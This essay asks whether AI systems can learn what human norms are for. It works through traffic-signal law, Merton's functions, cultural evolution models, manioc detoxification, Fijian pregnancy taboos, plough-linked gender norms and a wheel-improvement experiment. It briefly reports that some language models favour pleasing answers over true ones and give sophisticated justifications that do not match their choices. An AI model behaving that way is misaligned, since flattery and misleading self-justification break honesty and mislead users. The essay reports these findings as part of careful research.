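# Whether artificial systems can learn the purposes behind human norms without their evolutionary origins

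## What a norm's purpose can mean

Social norms are a community's shared standards of acceptable behaviour, which its members uphold by how they react to one another. They cover theft and promises, as well as queues, table manners and how close to stand in conversation. Many took shape in environments that have since changed, and the people who follow them often cannot say what they are for. Children still learn them, and adults can often tell when they should set a norm aside. Engineers now train artificial systems to act among people who hold these norms, but these systems have no ancestors who faced the earlier environments. Whether such a system can work out what a norm is for, or can only copy the behaviour, depends first on what "purpose" means.

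### Norms and sanctions

A norm differs from a shared habit in that people react when someone breaks it. Most people open doors with their right hand, and nobody minds when someone uses the left, but cutting into a queue or talking loudly on the phone at a funeral draws a reaction. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, use these cases to define their subject as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". By "socially maintained" they mean that other people's responses give each member an incentive to conform. Martinez (2024), in *Taught rules*, stresses that people who hold a norm regard a breach as wrong, whereas a break in mere routine would only surprise them.

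A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm. Most sanctions are small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists correction, disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip and the withdrawal of cooperation alongside ostracism and physical violence.

Some norms are also laws, and traffic rules have an unusually clear purpose. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Traffic-control signals* requires a driver facing a steady red light to stop and, except for certain permitted turns, wait until the signal changes. But many signals change only when a wire loop in the road detects a vehicle's metal, and a motorcycle can have too little metal to register. A motorcyclist at an empty junction at night could then face a light that stays red, and the wording of that general rule would have her wait forever. Nobody who knows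 what traffic lights are for thinks she should, because they are meant to keep crossing streams of traffic apart while giving each its turn, and this light never gives her one.

Pennsylvania's legislators dealt with the case in 2016 by amending the section that already covered signals that were out of operation. A signal that fails to detect a vehicle now counts as malfunctioning, so a driver may treat its red light as a stop sign. But PennDOT, the state's transport department, points out in its article *Throwback Thursday* that the law sets no waiting time after which a light counts as broken, and it advises common sense. Colorado's statute, *When signals are inoperative or malfunctioning* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, gives the time as "several time cycles", which leaves the driver to decide how many.

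Knowing what a norm is for includes knowing which exceptions its purpose does not support. A driver who reduced the purpose of red lights to preventing collisions would run a working one whenever the road looked clear, and PennDOT states explicitly that the law does not allow this. A plausible reason is that signals work partly by sparing drivers a judgement they sometimes get wrong.

### Four senses of purpose

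The purpose of a norm can mean what its designer intended, the stated reason its followers give for it, its selected function (the past effect that explains why it survived and spread), or the good it does now. Philosophers disagree over whether the word "function" should refer to the history or to the present effect. For the traffic light, all four meanings give roughly the same answer. Many other norms have no known designer, and their stated reason, selected function and present benefit differ.

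Robert Merton's *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957) is the classic statement of the difference between people's motives and the consequences of what they do. Merton, a sociologist, complained that his colleagues kept confusing the two, although they "vary independently". A manifest function is a consequence that helps a person or group to adapt and that they intended. A latent function is a helpful consequence that they neither intended nor recognised. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which is meant to bring rain but does not. An observer who considers only that purpose will call the ceremony superstition, which Merton objects is name-calling and explains nothing. The ceremony may strengthen the group by giving its scattered members a regular occasion to assemble and act together.

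Merton is right to say "may". Even if the ceremony does hold the group together, it may not have survived for that reason. A latent function is a present effect, so calling it a selected function requires evidence about the past, for instance that groups which dropped such ceremonies fell apart more often, or that people kept up the ceremonies that drew a crowd and let others lapse.

Punishment is a second example. People usually justify it by what it does to the offender. Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who wrote that hostility towards the lawbreaker has the "unique advantage" of uniting everybody else. A punishment could have that effect even if it deterred nobody.

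### Genetic and cultural evolution

The phrase "evolutionary origins" covers both the genetic evolution of human bodies, emotions and ways of learning, and the cultural evolution of human practices.

The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* explains the genetic process with finches, which inherit the shape of their beaks from their parents. If finches with larger beaks leave more offspring during a drought, the next generation has larger beaks on average. The drought is a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some traits survive better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives a human example, the widespread taste for fatty foods, which an evolutionary psychologist might explain by conditions in the distant past. The taste persists where fat is cheap and can do harm there, so its present effect no longer matches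 the function it was selected for. The encyclopedia's entry on norms reports that many researchers suspect selection also equipped people for norms, with emotions such as guilt and loyalty and a tendency to copy the majority or the prestigious. Researchers dispute how much of this children inherit and how much they learn.

In cultural evolution, practices vary, and people pass them on by copying rather than through genes. Selection happens when people copy or keep some practices more than others. No one needs to plan the result. Martinez traces the idea to David Hume, who held that the rule of property "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", without any explicit agreement.

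Martinez then works through a modern version, the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of why people with equal claims share equally. Two players each write down, without conferring, what percentage of a cake they demand. If the demands add up to more than 100, both players get nothing; otherwise each gets what they asked for. Any pair of demands that comes to exactly 100 is stable, 60 and 40 as much as 50 and 50, because neither player can gain by changing alone. Now let a large population play again and again. From time to time a player looks at another, picked at random, and if the other is doing better, adopts the other's demand with a probability proportional to the difference. The share *s* of the population that makes a given demand then changes roughly at the rate

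*s* × (*F* − *A*),

where *F* is the average payoff of that demand and *A* the average payoff across the whole population. Suppose 80 per cent demand half, 10 per cent demand 60 and 10 per cent demand 40. With random pairing, demanding half earns 45 on average, demanding 60 earns 6 and demanding 40 earns 40. The population average is 40.6, so the demand for half spreads and the other two shrink.

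Skyrms found that equal demands take over from almost any starting point if players who make the same demand meet slightly more often than they would by chance. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny reply that greedy players have good reason to seek out modest partners, and that equal division is much less likely to win if they do. Martinez adds that the model explains equal sharing but not why people resent those who take more. Martinez suggests that people teach a useful practice to children and newcomers by watching and correcting them, and that disapproval arises as part of this correction.

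The copying step matters most for the question of purpose. A player who copies a neighbour compares payoffs and doesn't need to know why the neighbour's demand earns more. A practice can therefore acquire a selected function that nobody in the population has ever known, as researchers have proposed for certain food taboos in Fiji.

Natural selection and cultural evolution are only loosely parallel. Genes pass from parents to offspring, while a person can pick up a cultural trait from any number of people, as *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* notes. Cultural evolution is also much faster, and *Cultural Incentive Learning* reports an influential proposal that humans evolved culture because this speed lets a population adapt quickly to a new environment. The two processes also affect each other, since a long-lived cultural practice is part of the environment in which natural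 selection acts.

An artificial system lacks both histories, but a human child also lacks part of them. She never faced the pressures that shaped the old practices around her, and she learns those practices second-hand, much as a machine does. Unlike the machine, she has a nervous system that selection shaped in her ancestors. If machines turn out to miss purposes that people grasp, their absence from the cultural past cannot be the whole explanation. The cause would have to lie in the child's inherited nervous system or in her richer experience growing up.

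### Conforming, knowing and caring

A person can conform to a norm without knowing anything about its purpose. Westra and Andrews describe someone who stands still on an escalator where others walk. People jostle her as they pass, which she finds unpleasant, so she starts to walk too. She does not need to form any view about what the others think, or even represent a rule.

Caring about a norm's purpose is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on norms separates instrumental from intrinsic motivation. A person with an instrumental motive complies to gain a reward, avoid a punishment or meet an expectation, and stops once that incentive is gone. A person with an intrinsic motive is moved to follow the norm regardless, though she may still override that motive, like a diner who believes in tipping but leaves nothing. But intrinsic motivation in this sense attaches to the norm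 itself rather than its purpose. A rider who would wait at the dead red light until morning, with no police around, respects the rule but doesn't understand what it is for. Someone can also understand a purpose without caring about it. A smuggler, for example, may know exactly what customs inspections are for and use that knowledge to evade them.

The philosopher Joshua May, who published a paper on the ethics of language models in *Nature* with researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence (UAB Reporter, 2026). A system shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This is close to the distinction between conforming and knowing, but it does not by itself settle whether a system will act on what it knows in every setting.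 *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 language models, found that some of them gave justifications typical of advanced moral reasoning for choices that fit a much cruder kind. A model's defence of a norm is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave.

### How artificial systems learn, and what would count as success

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. A procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the fragment that came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of writing, then usually train the result as an assistant. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more probable. *Robustness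 of large language models in moral judgements* notes that encouraging models to agree with users has had the side effect of making them favour pleasing answers over true ones.

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought a high reward. The woman on the escalator also learns from the results of her actions. If other agents sanction a reinforcement learner for breaching a norm, it loses reward but receives no explanation. Language models, by contrast, train on text full of stated reasons for norms and scholars' guesses at their selected functions. The sanctions in that text are mostly descriptions, not penalties the model itself receives.

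Asking a language model what a norm is for therefore proves little, since it may be repeating an explanation from its training text. Its behavior is a better test. A system has learned a norm's purpose if it acts correctly in new cases where the norm's wording and purpose diverge. In ordinary traffic, a driver who has learned only "wait at red" behaves the same as one who understands the signal, but the two behave differently when the light is out. People seem to manage such cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, count the ability to judge unfamiliar cases, and to decide that an established rule should give way, among the most remarkable features of the human moral mind.

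The case must be new to the learner. The broken traffic light is no longer new to a language model, because Pennsylvania and Colorado have published the answer. May and his co-authors call for questions that models have never seen, for much the same reason.

A single correct verdict is not enough either, because the verdict should hold when irrelevant details change and shift when relevant ones do. A lie to one's spouse can be excused because it hides plans for a surprise party, but not because it is Monday. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) measured this in nine leading models acting as agents in three simulated dilemmas. In one, a chemical leak was spreading while the agent had instructions to wait for legal review. Paraphrasing a scenario without altering any morally relevant detail changed how often a model took a given action by as much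 as 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three dilemmas. The study did not test whether the models knew what their instructions were for, but when a verdict depends on phrasing, the norm's purpose is not determining it.

Test failures also need careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, and that human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models do not. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that critics have underrated the models because they lacked fair comparisons. When leading models wrote marking guides for the analysis of moral cases, their guides included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written guides. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a case, but it does not show whether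 they would act on it.

Even a clear pass on a test would show that a system knows a norm's purpose, not that it cares about it. One could test a person's concern by removing the rewards and sanctions and seeing whether the behaviour lasts. The result is harder to interpret for a trained network, because the network keeps the behaviour it learned in training after the rewards stop.

The tester also has to specify which purpose counts before marking a learner's answer right or wrong. Suppose irrigation freed a Hopi village from its dependence on rain. The village could then drop its rain ceremony if the purpose is to bring rain, but irrigation makes no difference if the purpose is to bring scattered people together. If the purpose that counts is the selected function, identifying it takes evidence about how the practice came to survive, which watching the village today may not provide.

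## Field and historical studies of where practices come from

Food practices give some of the clearest evidence about selected functions, because a poison harms people whatever they believe about it, and a chemist can measure how much of it a practice removes. The standard example is manioc preparation in the Amazon, though scholars still disagree about what it shows.

### Manioc among the Tukanoans

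Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that yields well in poor soil and drought. It contains compounds, chiefly linamarin, that release hydrogen cyanide. An intact root keeps linamarin apart from linamarase, an enzyme that breaks it down. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that pounding or crushing ruptures the root's cells and mixes the two. The reaction releases cyanide, which can then wash out or evaporate.

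The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on "bitter" varieties of manioc, which contain a lot of cyanide. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, made their method of preparing it famous in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces the passage. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink. The fibre and starch have to sit for two more days before the women bake them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

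The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages of this work and found that it dropped at every stage until it was negligible, according to Mercier and Morin in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* Figures from a different process, making dry cassava flour in Brazil, suggest roughly how much each step removes. *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in the fresh root, 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding barely changes the total, although it starts the chemical breakdown. A cook who judged each step by its immediate result would probably think grinding the least useful.

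Henrich calls the steps in processing bitter manioc "causally opaque", meaning that a person can't readily infer what they do or how they depend on one another. Boiling manioc removes or reduces the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the procedure's goal is to remove the bitterness and experiments with dropping steps. Her shorter method produces food that isn't bitter and frees hours for her children, but years or decades later the family falls ill.

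The mother in this story sensibly forms a hypothesis about the method's purpose and tests it, and the result supports her hypothesis. But her evidence fits two purposes equally well, and telling them apart would take longer than any experiment she would run. Watching her neighbours would not help, because the method works and she would rarely, if ever, see anyone poisoned.

Henrich also offers a historical test, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are*. Early in the seventeenth century, the Portuguese brought manioc to West Africa without the Amazonian methods for processing it. The crop quickly spread and became a staple, but effective processing did not readily reappear. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious health problem in Africa. Some groups there have developed methods that work, but these spread slowly, and in some places the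 local processing even raises the cyanide content.

### Taste, labour and yield

Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that the Tukanoans copy blindly. Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps make the root less bitter and keep people from getting sick the same day. Only the final two-day wait seems to need faith in tradition, so Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it changes the taste. She replied that the wait improves fermentation, which gives the bread a sourer flavour and a more bread-like texture, and that the Tukanoans prefer both. She added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort". People also commented on how well a woman made her bread, so a cook who skipped the wait might be criticised.

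This weakens Henrich's best example, though it doesn't settle the matter. The Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up eating it, in which case conformity could have preceded the taste. Mercier and Morin concede this and propose giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait. If everyone preferred the sour bread, that would show that the Tukanoans have a reason of their own for waiting, but not whether the wait also survived because families who waited stayed healthier. The practice could have been selected for safety even though people give taste as their reason, or safety could be a lucky side effect of the taste.

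The difference would matter if a trader arrived with a powder that soured the dough at once. A cook who waited only for the flavour would stop waiting, and would then be in the same position as Henrich's imaginary mother.

Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, ask why the Tukanoans grow the poisonous varieties at all, and point to the higher yields of the more toxic plants. Yet Tukanoan women choose which variety to plant mainly by the food they intend to make from it. Wilson and Dufour suggest that earlier growers had already selected varieties with high enough yields, which has left women today free to think about the cooking. If so, yield helps explain why the toxic varieties are there, though growers now choose among varieties for other reasons.

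Other critics object to the moral that readers draw from the African case. Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, calls it a nonsense comparison. Africans who skipped the long processing saved much labour, and many may have avoided starvation because manioc grew where other crops failed. Nobody in the story has weighed those gains against the poisoning. The farmers were trying to get by rather than devoting themselves to reasoning, and the story compares perhaps a day of their thinking with many generations of trial and error. Hoffman also points out that people who tell the story chose it because the damage would be especially hard to detect by reasoning.

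These are good objections to the advice that people should generally trust tradition over reason. They are weaker against the narrower claim that someone who watches or performs the practice will struggle to find out what the last steps do. Hoffman himself calls the resulting sickness "not easily traceable to the plant".

Hoffman also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as Benquo (2019), where a commenter called DirectedEvolution disputed the narrower claim too. The commenter argued that people would notice the danger of badly prepared cassava because it can make them dizzy and sick within four to six hours. The commenter also suggested, as pure conjecture, that Amazonian peoples may have evolved to clear cyanide better, which would make the comparison with Africa invalid. The first point is correct, but it concerns acute poisoning, and Henrich's argument depends on chronic poisoning.

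A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay brought up a case from Mozambique in which people did know the rule. Hans Rosling, then a district doctor there, investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the area had always known that cassava needed three days of processing before it was fit to eat. But after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold theirs, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They knew roughly what the processing was for, but because everybody had followed the rule, nobody had heard of a person with these symptoms, so the farmers had little idea how much they were risking.

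### Fish taboos in Fiji

Unlike manioc processing, which is mainly a technique, the food taboos of Yasawa Island in Fiji are norms in the full sense, because villagers believe that breaking them brings social or supernatural sanctions. Henrich and Henrich studied these taboos in three villages where people get most of their protein from reef fish (*The evolution of cultural adaptations*, 2010).

Some of those fish carry ciguatera toxins. A microscopic organism that lives among seaweed produces the toxins, which build up along the food chain and usually reach dangerous levels in large predators. Poisoning causes diarrhoea and tingling or numbness, can last for months and occasionally kills. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass to an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning after eating seafood. Those who had been poisoned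 averaged 2.1 episodes each.

The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo in pregnancy (70 women answered) and while breastfeeding (61 women). They chose a mix of ordinary local foods and species that the scientific literature describes as toxic. The most common taboos in pregnancy were moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, each reported by more than 87 per cent of the women. All five were among the toxic species. When the women named taboo foods unprompted, most also mentioned red snapper, another highly toxic fish. Fewer than 5 per cent reported a taboo on staples such as yams and cassava. Villagers regularly eat the banned animals at other times, and they prize turtle and moray eel.

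To test whether the taboos reduced poisoning, the team collected reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had been poisoned at different times of life.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Poisonings per year | Reduction from the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Pregnant | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
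| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

The figure for the last 28 weeks is a fairer measure for pregnancy, because many women with morning sickness avoid all fish in the first three months.

Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that these rates do not prove that the taboos caused them. Nearly every woman keeps the taboos, so there is no comparison group of mothers who ignored them. Something else about pregnancy and nursing might lower the risk. The rates also depend on women's memories of illnesses from years before. However, breastfeeding women need more food and report craving fish, which should have raised their poisoning rate.

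The women's explanations were much less uniform than their lists of banned fish. In the book passage that The Scholar's Stage quotes, Henrich recalls that many said they did not know and found the question odd, while others said it was custom. Some thought the baby might be harmed, and a fair number of these said shark gives a baby rough skin and moray eel gives it smelly joints. Henrich thinks many made up a reason because he had asked for one.

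The women who mentioned rough skin and smelly joints were wrong about the mechanism but right that the danger is to the baby. A woman who believes the rule protects her baby can see why it applies during pregnancy and why it might lapse once the child is weaned. But she would still refuse a shark that a laboratory had certified free of toxin. People can therefore understand a norm's purpose to different degrees, and the more they understand, the more new cases they can handle correctly.

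DirectedEvolution suspects that the women knew more than they told. They may have been teasing the anthropologists, or passing on a colourful story while understanding that shark is bad for babies, much as parents warn children that a funny face will stick. Some evidence suggests that the relevant facts were within reach. Yasawans have a name for fish poisoning, *ika gaga*, and describe its symptoms much as doctors do. People interviewed elsewhere in Fiji for *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* listed moray eel and red snapper as toxic, and some could say when the fish were poisonous or which part of the body held the poison. But the Yasawan women didn't reliably connect this knowledge with the taboo.

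The women would hardly have learned the connection from personal experience. The average woman in the study spent 2.7 years pregnant. At the ordinary rate of 7 poisonings per hundred years of adult life, fewer than one woman in five would ever be poisoned while pregnant, even without any taboo. A poisoned woman would then have to trace her baby's later trouble to that one meal. Henrich and Henrich make the same point more generally in *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to their study, where they call the available information "both rare and noisy".

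The women learned the taboos from other people. When the team asked 44 of them how they had learned, most named mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned direct experience. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one woman received 60 nominations. If wise women tend to hold the more protective version of a taboo, their influence could spread that version and preserve it, even if nobody knows why it protects.

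Some women banned safe foods, including freshwater eel, which carries no toxin but which villagers regard as very similar to the moray. The researchers guessed that women who had received unclear instruction extended the moray taboo to the eel. If so, these women should be less sure of the local rules in general. As expected, their other answers matched the majority view less often, 87 per cent of the time compared with 93 per cent for women who did not ban freshwater eel. A learner who knows only which animals are forbidden has to extend the rule by resemblance, which is a poor guide to where ciguatera accumulates.

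### Norms that outlast their environment

A norm can survive the environment that favoured it for several reasons. People may be unable to tell whether a practice still protects them from illness or the danger has gone away, since nobody falls ill in either case. The first person to abandon an outdated norm also faces punishment, because everyone else still enforces it. And people who learn from their elders learn practices that suited the conditions in which the elders lived.

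Economists have looked for such survivals in large historical datasets. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested an older proposal by the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with minding small children, so, she argued, men came to dominate field work where farmers used ploughs, and people there came to see the home as the natural place for women. The three economists linked anthropologists' records of which ethnic groups had traditionally used the plough to populations living today.

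Descendants of plough users held less equal views about women's roles, and the women among them took less part in paid work, business ownership and politics. The pattern appeared between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district. Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough, so the study compared places whose land suits crops that benefit greatly from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, with places suited to crops that benefit less, such as millet and sorghum. It also looked at children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who had grown up in the same country, under the same laws, people with a plough heritage still held less equal views, although most had presumably never used a plough.

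The immigrant comparison is the most informative part of the study because it separates the norm from its original farming setting. It suggests that parents and communities pass the norm on after that setting has disappeared. It does not show that the norm ever had a selected function. The division of labour may have been useful to farming households, and the belief that women belong at home may have been a by-product that outlived it.

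Giuliano and Nunn later asked why some peoples hold on to tradition more than others. Nunn (2022), in *History as Evolution*, explains the value of tradition as a saving: it lets people make decisions efficiently in complex environments. The saving depends on how much the world has changed since the tradition formed. Suppose that a well-suited practice is worth 10 to a family, and that working one out from scratch always succeeds but costs 3, leaving 7. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the older generation follow a practice that suited their own environment. If the chance that the environment has since changed is one in ten, copying an elder is worth on average

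10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1,

which beats working it out. If that chance is four in ten, copying is worth only 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the family does better to think for itself.

Their study, *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), tested this prediction with reconstructed climate records from the years 500 to 1900, divided into 20-year generations. They measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next where each population's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors lived with more variation place less importance on tradition in surveys today and have kept fewer ancestral customs. The result supports the idea that the habit of trusting tradition itself evolves. As with the plough, the evidence is a correlation across populations that differ in many other ways.

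This habit works less well when conditions change quickly. The Scholar's Stage observes that modern societies have moved through successive stages of population growth and decline, each lasting only two or three generations, with large changes in how people work, marry and raise families. A tradition suited to one stage would not have time to form before that stage ended. The age of a custom is therefore weak evidence that it still does any good.

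### Telling a selected function from a good story

With enough thought, people can find a plausible function for almost any custom. Henrich proposes one for a ritual of the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, who heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who return to places where they have succeeded become predictable, and caribou learn to avoid those places. The cracks were probably close to random, so the ritual could have kept the hunters from becoming predictable. This explanation may be right, but testing it would require a comparison of catches with and without the ritual, or at least evidence that groups with more evasive prey were more likely to adopt such rituals.

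In the LessWrong discussion under Benquo's post, a commenter called fiddler used invented numbers to show how little an explanation found after the fact adds to the evidence for an effect. The example was a vaccine trial in which a dosing mistake appeared to improve the results. If the trial leaves a 32 per cent chance that the improvement is real, and scientists would find an explanation afterwards 99 per cent of the time for a real improvement and 90 per cent of the time for a fluke, hearing the explanation should raise the probability only to 34 per cent. A theory that predicted the improvement before the trial would be much stronger evidence, because people seldom predict effects that don't exist. If the chance of such a prediction were 50 per cent for a real effect and 5 per cent for a false one, the same trial would leave a probability of 82 per cent. The same reasoning applies to customs.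 A function that a scholar thinks up after seeing a custom adds little evidence unless it also predicts something not yet observed, in which case it can add a lot.

The Fijian study contains both a test that could have failed and explanations made after the fact. The researchers chose the toxic species from published toxicology, and the women's taboos could easily have fallen on other foods. But taboos on shark and turtle became less common during breastfeeding, and the researchers explained this afterward, as they admit, by saying that nursing mothers need the calories or that the toxins threaten infants less. If the taboos had stayed the same, that would have been just as easy to explain.

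Researchers can also check whether a custom occurs where the problem it supposedly solves occurs. The Kantu of Borneo choose garden plots by the species and calls of birds, which in effect scatters the plots at random. The anthropologist Michael Dove argued that this reduces risk by keeping them from assuming that recently flooded land is safe and from crowding onto land where a neighbour did well. According to Henrich, the practice seems to have spread since rice cultivation arrived in the seventeenth century, and it is rare or undeveloped among foragers, recent rice growers and farmers who irrigate. That pattern fits the proposed function, but neighbouring peoples also copy one another, so contact between groups may partly explain where bird augury is found.

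A larger comparison has a similar weakness. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that cooks in hotter climates use more spices, especially those that kill bacteria best. Cooks also tend to use fresh rather than cooked coriander leaf and other heat-sensitive herbs. This preserves both the herbs' effect on microbes and their flavour, so a cook with no interest in bacteria would do the same. As with sour manioc bread, taste and health are both reasons for the same behaviour, and the behaviour alone cannot show which of them shaped it.

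Some customs have no function. Henrich and Henrich describe a learner who admires the best hunter in the village and cannot tell whether his success comes from his arrows, his early rising, his taste for carrots or his prayers. It makes sense for the learner to copy every habit that takes little effort. Useless habits then spread along with useful ones, and some may become arbitrary norms, which people enforce even though their content does not directly affect anyone's welfare. Cyanide measurements and poisoning histories can show that some traditions are adaptive, so The Scholar's Stage goes too far in concluding that there is no way to tell adaptive traditions from random accumulation. Its conclusion is still a fair warning about customs that nobody has studied in this way.

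Researchers also dispute how much of culture comes from copying. In *Decision-making, Cultural Transmission and Adaptation in Economic Anthropology*, Henrich argues that weighing advantages and disadvantages is not the main source of well-adapted customs, though he doesn't deny that people sometimes do it. Many anthropologists hold the view he rejects, that people mostly adopt practices because they judge them useful. On that view, individuals try alternatives without risking much, their decisions become rules, and children inherit the rules. Henrich objects that people often lack the information such decisions require. For example, farmers in the Honduran town of Oroquina plant maize together with hardier sorghum. To calculate the right mixture, they would need to know the average yield of each crop and how much it varies, as well as the same figures for rice or millet, which they have never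 planted.

Henrich's critics answer that trial and error is itself a kind of reasoning. DirectedEvolution argues that the elaborate arrows of Tierra del Fuego could have come from generations of makers who tried refinements and kept the ones that flew better. Later makers would then have learned the full craft but not the reasons behind it. *Food taboos*, a review of how such rules arise, similarly infers that people "must have noticed" the effects of harmful foods before they banned them, which would mean that someone once knew the purpose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) objects that if a clever Fuegian could have reasoned out the whole technique, clever European explorers should have managed it too. It also complains that Henrich leaves "cultural evolution" rather mysterious as an explanation.

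The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because people can judge a practice's results without knowing its function. A cook who keeps the recipe that tastes better, or an arrow-maker who keeps the design that flies straighter, is judging a result she can observe. Whether she can also discover the function depends on how soon and how often its effects appear. An arrow-maker can see a bad arrow miss the same afternoon, but cyanide takes years to cripple people, and most women in Yasawa would never have been poisoned while pregnant. Deliberate improvement explains practices with quick, frequent effects well, but selective copying seems to be the better explanation when the effects are slow or rare.

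Neither Dufour nor the Henrichs descended from people who had lived under these pressures. They made progress on understanding what the practices do by collecting information that villagers did not get from daily life, such as cyanide levels at each stage of cooking, the medical literature on ciguatera and the histories of 269 pregnancies. An artificial system with such records could reason from them too. A system with only recordings of women grating manioc would be no better able to work out the purpose than the mother who concluded that it was to remove the bitterness.

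## Experiments on people who copy or improve what they do not understand

Nobody can rerun the history of manioc processing to find out what its inventors understood, so psychologists have set up small tasks in which they can watch a technique improve or a useless step survive, and then test what the participants know about it. Much of the argument relies on two of these tasks. In one, students try to make a wheel go faster, and in the other, an adult opens a puzzle box using more steps than it needs.

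### A wheel that gets faster

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the wheel experiment in 2019, having run it with 140 university students in Lille, France. The wheel had four spokes in a cross, each carrying a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions along it, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights to match, and the wheel rolled one metre down a sloping track while a program timed it. Each student had five tries to make the wheel roll as fast as possible.

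The students worked in chains of five, with each person standing for a generation. Everyone after the first saw the last two arrangements the previous person had tried and how fast each had gone. Part of a student's pay depended on how well the next person did.

Two properties determine the wheel's speed. Placing the weights close to the hub lowers the wheel's moment of inertia, which makes it easier to spin. Making the wheel heavier towards the top and the downhill side gives it a better start. The two conflict somewhat, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin. After the five tries, each student looked at pictures of ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. Five pairs tested each property.

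In the 14 chains that passed on only wheels, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The average score for understanding was 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Random guessing would have scored 3.3, so the students knew something about the wheel, but the fifth generation knew no more than the first, which had no earlier wheels to copy.

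A student who inherits a good wheel can change it a little and go back if the change makes it slower. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes the general requirement as selective copying of successful solutions. But the Lille students' search was also guided by a tendency to keep the wheel balanced or make it heavier at the top and on the downhill side, which spared them many hopeless arrangements.

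The students also knew what the wheel was for. The experimenters had told them to make it fast, and a screen showed its speed after every try. They did not know how the weights produced that speed. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve something without understanding its mechanism when they know the goal and can see the results straight away. A Tukanoan cook cannot see straight away how much cyanide is left in the food.

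### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next person, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed from one generation to the next.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only 6 received a theory that covered both properties. Another 15 read only about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 read only about placing the weights unevenly, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who had read about the hub built compact, balanced wheels, and in the test they did better on that property and worse on the other. Students who had read about uneven placement showed the reverse pattern.

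Students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same lopsided knowledge. So an inherited theory probably did harm by narrowing what its reader tried, since a student who never built an unbalanced wheel could not see how one would behave. With only two properties, knowing one better made up for knowing the other worse. In a problem with many properties, knowing one better would hardly offset neglecting the rest.

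A theory of how the wheel works plays the same role as a stated reason for a norm. The Lille results suggest that a correct but incomplete reason can keep a learner from discovering the rest of the explanation. This could matter for language models, which learn many stated reasons along with the norms.

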